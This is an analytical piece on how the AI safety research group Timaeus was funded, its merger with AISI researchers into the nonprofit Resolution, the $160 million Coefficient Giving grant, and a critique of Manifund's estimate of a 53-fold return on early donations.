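In its July 2024 appeal, Timaeus named four sources for the $800,000 it had raised since October 2023. Besides Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, they were the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which supports AI safety projects. The appeal does not say how much each gave, but subtracting the known awards gives an estimate for the last two together:

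| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manifund donors, 2023 | $144,650 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023 | $426,000 |
| Lightspeed Grants | $29,400 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF (remainder) | $199,950 |
| Total stated by Timaeus | $800,000 |

The remainder is approximate. If Timaeus rounded its total to the nearest $100,000, the true figure could be up to $50,000 higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that the 2023 awards arrived in full and that Timaeus counted Lightspeed's money under the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Without Lightspeed, the remainder would be $229,350.

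The dates are a bigger problem because Manifund's regrantors began giving in August 2023, before the period that Timaeus mentions. Timaeus probably counted those gifts, since it lists Manifund as a source. If it left out most of them, the other two funds could have given well over $300,000, but about $200,000 is still the most likely figure.

Manifund puts the money Timaeus raised in 2023 at $599,700. The regrants and Tallinn's awards account for nearly all of that, so the total is too low if either of the smaller funds gave before the end of the year.

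The four sources were not entirely separate. In the 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed also recommended that about $760,000 of Tallinn's money go to the Long-Term Future Fund. Some of the Manifund money probably also came from him, because a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant had paid for most of the smaller regrantors' budgets. Tallinn's direct awards made up 57% of the $800,000, and his total share may have been higher.

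Timaeus was also applying to the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies and AI safety research. The application probably failed or led to only a small grant, because Hoogland did not mention Foresight in his August 2026 note on the sources of Timaeus's remaining runway. He named the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though he did not present the list as complete.

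## Large grants, the merger into Resolution and the value of giving early

### Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants

In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Timaeus, totaling $1,557,000. Timaeus's earlier awards whose amounts are public total about $1.2 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, funded most of the grants that Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended.

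Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* explains the grant in two sentences. The money was for operating expenses, and Timaeus hoped to use SLT to understand how a model's architecture and training data determine the way it generalises to inputs outside that data. This "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". The explanation describes Timaeus's agenda without arguing for it. Kidd had published several reservations with a gift of $20,000. Open Philanthropy gave 78 times as much and published none. It may well have had some, but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone there had checked the mathematics.

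Manifund (2026) gives a higher total for the year, listing grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. The smaller is presumably the January pair, rounded and counted as one. The $2 million grant could be real, but it is unconfirmed, because the entries that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures published for Timaeus cover only the $1,557,000. In February 2025 Timaeus expected about $2.5 million for the year, which is too little to include both grants, so the $2 million grant would have had to come later or cover more than one year. A later grant would help explain how the team grew from eight to about 20 by the following spring.

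### The UK AI Security Institute's money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began funding research at Timaeus around the same time. Neither organization gives the amount in its accounts of the work, but Timaeus's forecast of $2.5 million allows a rough guess. Subtracting the Open Philanthropy grants and the $303,000 still due from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round leaves about $640,000 for AISI and all other funders.

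AISI's standard grants were smaller than that. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that awards £50,000 to £200,000 per project and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. But the fund opened in March 2025, after Timaeus had announced the partnership, so the first money probably didn't come from it.

The partnership began with two projects. One was singular psychometrics, which Timaeus never published. The other, as Timaeus described it in February 2025, concerned "weight exfiltration", the theft of a model by copying its weights off the developer's computers. If the weights compress well, a thief has less data to transfer, and Timaeus wanted to know whether SLT sets a limit on how much they can be compressed.

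The result was a paper by Urdshals, Lau, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Suppose that a user of a model will accept a rise of ε in its loss. The number of bits needed to write down the weights is then roughly

bits ≈ λ · log₂(1/ε)

where λ is the learning coefficient. With a tolerance of 1/256, a model with two weights and a λ of 1 needs about eight bits. If λ is ¼, because many settings of the weights do almost equally well, two bits are enough.

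To test the idea, the team took language models from the open Pythia series, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points in their training. They rounded each model's weights to a limited set of values and looked for the smallest set that kept the rise in loss to 0.5. Over a long stretch of training, the size of that set rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fits leave out some training checkpoints, and Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their LLC estimates depend on the estimation program's settings and probably differ from the true values. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that the LLC measures something real in large models. It is less useful for protecting a model's weights from theft, because the conclusions are about the measurement.

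The collaboration may have mattered more than the paper. The paper's acknowledgements thank Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Jacob Pfau of its Alignment Team for advice. About eight months later, both were founding an organisation with three of the authors.

### Why the two teams merged

Timaeus announced in June 2026 that it was merging into a new nonprofit, which launched as Sequent and later became Resolution. Of the seven founders, four came from Timaeus (Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi) and three from AISI (Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts). Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is in charge. The research area directors choose their own topics and staff but report to him.

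Resolution wants better reasons to trust a superintelligent AI before anyone trains it. An AI may behave well in every test its developers can run and still behave badly in situations they can't reproduce. The founders hope to use theory, backed by experiments, to predict when good behaviour will carry over to such situations. They know of no single approach that is likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several at once.

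The two teams brought different expertise. AISI's team worked on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides and a weaker judge picks the winner. Theorists can sometimes prove that honest argument is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof is of little use if ordinary training never reaches that strategy. Learning theory might show whether it does. In the founders' comparison, researchers may be able to use SLT to find the "knobs" that control what a model learns, and oversight to work out how to set them.

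None of this requires a merger, since separate groups can collaborate. The founders' answer is partly about speed. If groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence is only a few years away, they will get through very few rounds. The rest of the case concerns resources:

- Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automating research, which takes a lot of computing. It planned to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and at least ten times more if the automation worked, and thought one large organisation would find this easier than several small ones.
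- AI companies may keep their strongest models from outside researchers who lack good security. A large organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects.

The bet on automation is the least certain part. The founders cited AI's recent success in mathematics, including the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but conceded that today's models lack the judgement to choose which theorems to prove. They referred readers to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, and said they were not confident that automation would work in time.

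### What smaller groups may lose

Resolution's founders admit that they may make things harder for other organisations. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, so it will be recruiting the same people that new groups need as founders. It does not plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring, and concedes that this may reduce their opportunities. Timaeus itself started with such people, including its first research assistants.

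The proposed remedies are mostly promises. Resolution intends to publish openly, recommend smaller groups to funders and share its automation tools where security permits. It has some incentive to hold back on the last two, because being a single target for donors and having tight security are among the reasons for being large.

Smaller groups may also have lost a funder. AISI's Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, a grant programme backed by governments, companies and charities. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI announced the first 60 awards, from a total of £27 million, and said that applications for another round would open in the summer. In *The Alignment Project*, AISI now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI gives no reason there, but the departure of senior members of the team to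 Resolution is an obvious possibility. If that was the cause, the merger has ended awards of up to £1 million each to outside researchers, at least for now.

### The $160 million grant

Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The base grant is 43 times what Timaeus expected to have for all of 2025. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The base grant also includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution will use to support other alignment research and shared services for the field. This is Resolution's most concrete remedy for smaller groups, although it has not disclosed the size of the budget.

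In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's work in those areas calls the award the funder's "largest ever AI safety grant" and an example of committing large sums from the start when it has high conviction. The post describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving that is scaling up rigorous alignment research. It does not mention Timaeus or SLT, or explain why this plan deserved more money than others.

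Coefficient Giving prefers to give early because it thinks AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. It also expects other donors to bring much more money into the field, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to spend it well, since hiring and planning take time however much money there is. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Resolution's grant is nearly as large as the 2024 total.

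Coefficient Giving now makes decisions faster and with fewer checks. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. Six weeks was not unusually quick. Twelve days after a first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The $160 million award may have been scrutinized more closely than a typical grant, but nothing published shows how it was reviewed.

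Depending on one donor is a risk for an organisation that used to have at least six. Resolution hopes to find others later, and mentions the OpenAI Foundation and the money that Anthropic's stock market listing could release. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven cofounders say they will give away 80% of theirs. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the new funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two listings. This money would be awkward for Resolution, because donors whose wealth consists of AI shares would lose money if people heeded a warning its founders may want to give. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they might find that alignment is too hard and "need to yell" about it.

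### How Manifund gets a 53-fold return

Manifund used the merger to ask what the 2023 donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Timaeus gets the credit for 20% of Resolution's grant, which is $32 million.
2. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a return of about 53 to 1.
4. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's whole regranting programme has cost so far.

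The logic comes from venture capital. If a company sells the same fraction of itself in every funding round, its value rises in proportion to the amount it raises. Manifund states that it assumes this, and that it also assumes all the donations in a year form one round.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The $52 million is conditional, so a cautious investor would leave it out for now. Manifund also says it is unclear how much of the grant to credit to Timaeus.

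| Share credited to Timaeus | Return, base grant only | Value of the regrant | Return, full grant | Value of the regrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9-fold | $1.29 million | 13-fold | $1.91 million |
| 20% | 36-fold | $5.15 million | 53-fold | $7.63 million |
| 50% | 90-fold | $12.88 million | 133-fold | $19.08 million |

The regrant falls about $50,000 short of repaying the programme with the base grant alone and Manifund's own 20%. With the full grant, Timaeus needs a share of at least 13.6%. If the Long-Term Future Fund and AISTOF gave their estimated $200,000 before the end of 2023, the return on the full grant drops to 40-fold.

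Manifund calls 20% conservative, and more than half of the founders came from Timaeus, which supports that view. Coefficient Giving's description suggests the figure may be too high. If it was mainly backing Irving, it might have given Resolution nearly as much without Timaeus, and even 5% could be too high. No one outside Coefficient Giving can determine whether it would have done so.

Manifund also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year from 2024 to 2026, the 2023 donors' stake would have shrunk to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original size. The 53-fold return would then fall to 27-fold, and the regrant would be worth $3.9 million. The regrant would have repaid the programme only if Timaeus had sold no more than about 12% a year.

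Some of what remains would have come to almost any AI safety group that survived. Coefficient Giving's spending in this area is on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Dividing Manifund's figure by six to adjust for that growth reduces it to about ninefold. This correction is crude, because it uses one funder and starts a year late, but it is too large to ignore.

### Is later funding a measure of success?

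Investors price a startup by estimating its future profits, and they lose money if they guess wrong. As a grantmaker, Coefficient Giving gets no such correction, because it will receive nothing back from Resolution whether the research succeeds or fails. The $160 million is therefore evidence of little beyond Coefficient Giving's confidence. Resolution's founders say that all of their approaches could fail. If they do, Manifund's method will still show a 53-fold return on the regrant, even though the $160 million will have been a cost.

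The method also ignores what would have happened without the gift. A donor's impact is only the difference the donation made, whereas an investor owns a share of a company even if someone else would have bought it. Richardson, writing for Manifund, had already conceded that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, so the regrantors can claim credit only for an earlier start, by a few months. Manifund argues that even this is very valuable, because the forecast *AI 2040* gives the leading AI company a lead of only three months when it fully automates its research. But that is a lead over rival companies, and Manifund would need a further argument to show that three months of a small group's work in 2023 are worth as much as three months at such a moment.

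Manifund also picked this example from more than 300 grants made by its regrantors, and wrote about it after the $160 million arrived. It suggests that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure, which is a reason not to expect a similar return from the next one. Manifund can fairly reply that venture investors expect most of their choices to fail and judge the fund as a whole, so a single grant that repaid the entire programme would be a good result even if all the others were worthless. By that standard, the comparison with the $5.2 million matters more than the 53-fold return, but it holds only with the full grant, a share of at least 13.6% and little dilution.

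### Proposals to repay early donors

Manifund's larger argument, which doesn't depend on the exact figure, is that investors who spot a good company early get rich and have more to invest, whereas donors who spot a good nonprofit early get nothing and few people notice. Manifund thinks this leads to "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay so that it can save its own money. Abramovitch's decision to stop giving once the Survival and Flourishing Fund had stepped in was a mild example.

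Manifund's preferred solution is an impact market, in which early donors would hold a claim to part of the credit for a project and could sell it to later funders. The regrantors might then have sold their claims at the merger and put the money into new projects. Until such a market exists, Manifund advises donors to look for people who gave early to projects that later did well, instead of checking only whether a fund has supported famous names. Manifund stands to gain from this advice because it raises money for its own regranting programme.

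A commenter on Manifund's essay suggested a simpler arrangement. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later gave it $500,000, $50,000 of the later grant would go back to the small funder. Small funders currently have reason to avoid projects that Coefficient Giving would support anyway. Repayment would make those projects the best ones to choose, because the small funder could use the money again. The commenter thought this worthwhile if small funders are faster and do more good per dollar.

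Another commenter compared the idea to speculation grants and to Lightcone Commons, a newer funding scheme that apparently repays early donors by default without increasing their budgets. This commenter would repay anyone who had backed an excellent project, even if they hadn't joined a scheme.

In Timaeus's case, repaying the regrantors' $143,150 would have been cheap, since it was about 9% of what Open Philanthropy gave in January 2025. The regrantors could then have spent the money on other new projects, a year and a half after their first gifts. A funder that gets back half of what it gives, and keeps granting what it gets back, can eventually make $2 million of grants with $1 million.

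But either the project would receive 9% less or the large funder would have to add 9% to cover the repayment. A large funder has little reason to pay for gifts that donors have already made, unless it believes the promise of repayment will bring forward better projects in future. Repayment would also reward small funders for guessing what Coefficient Giving likes. They would get nothing back for funding a good project that no large funder wants, even though that is the kind of project that most needs them.
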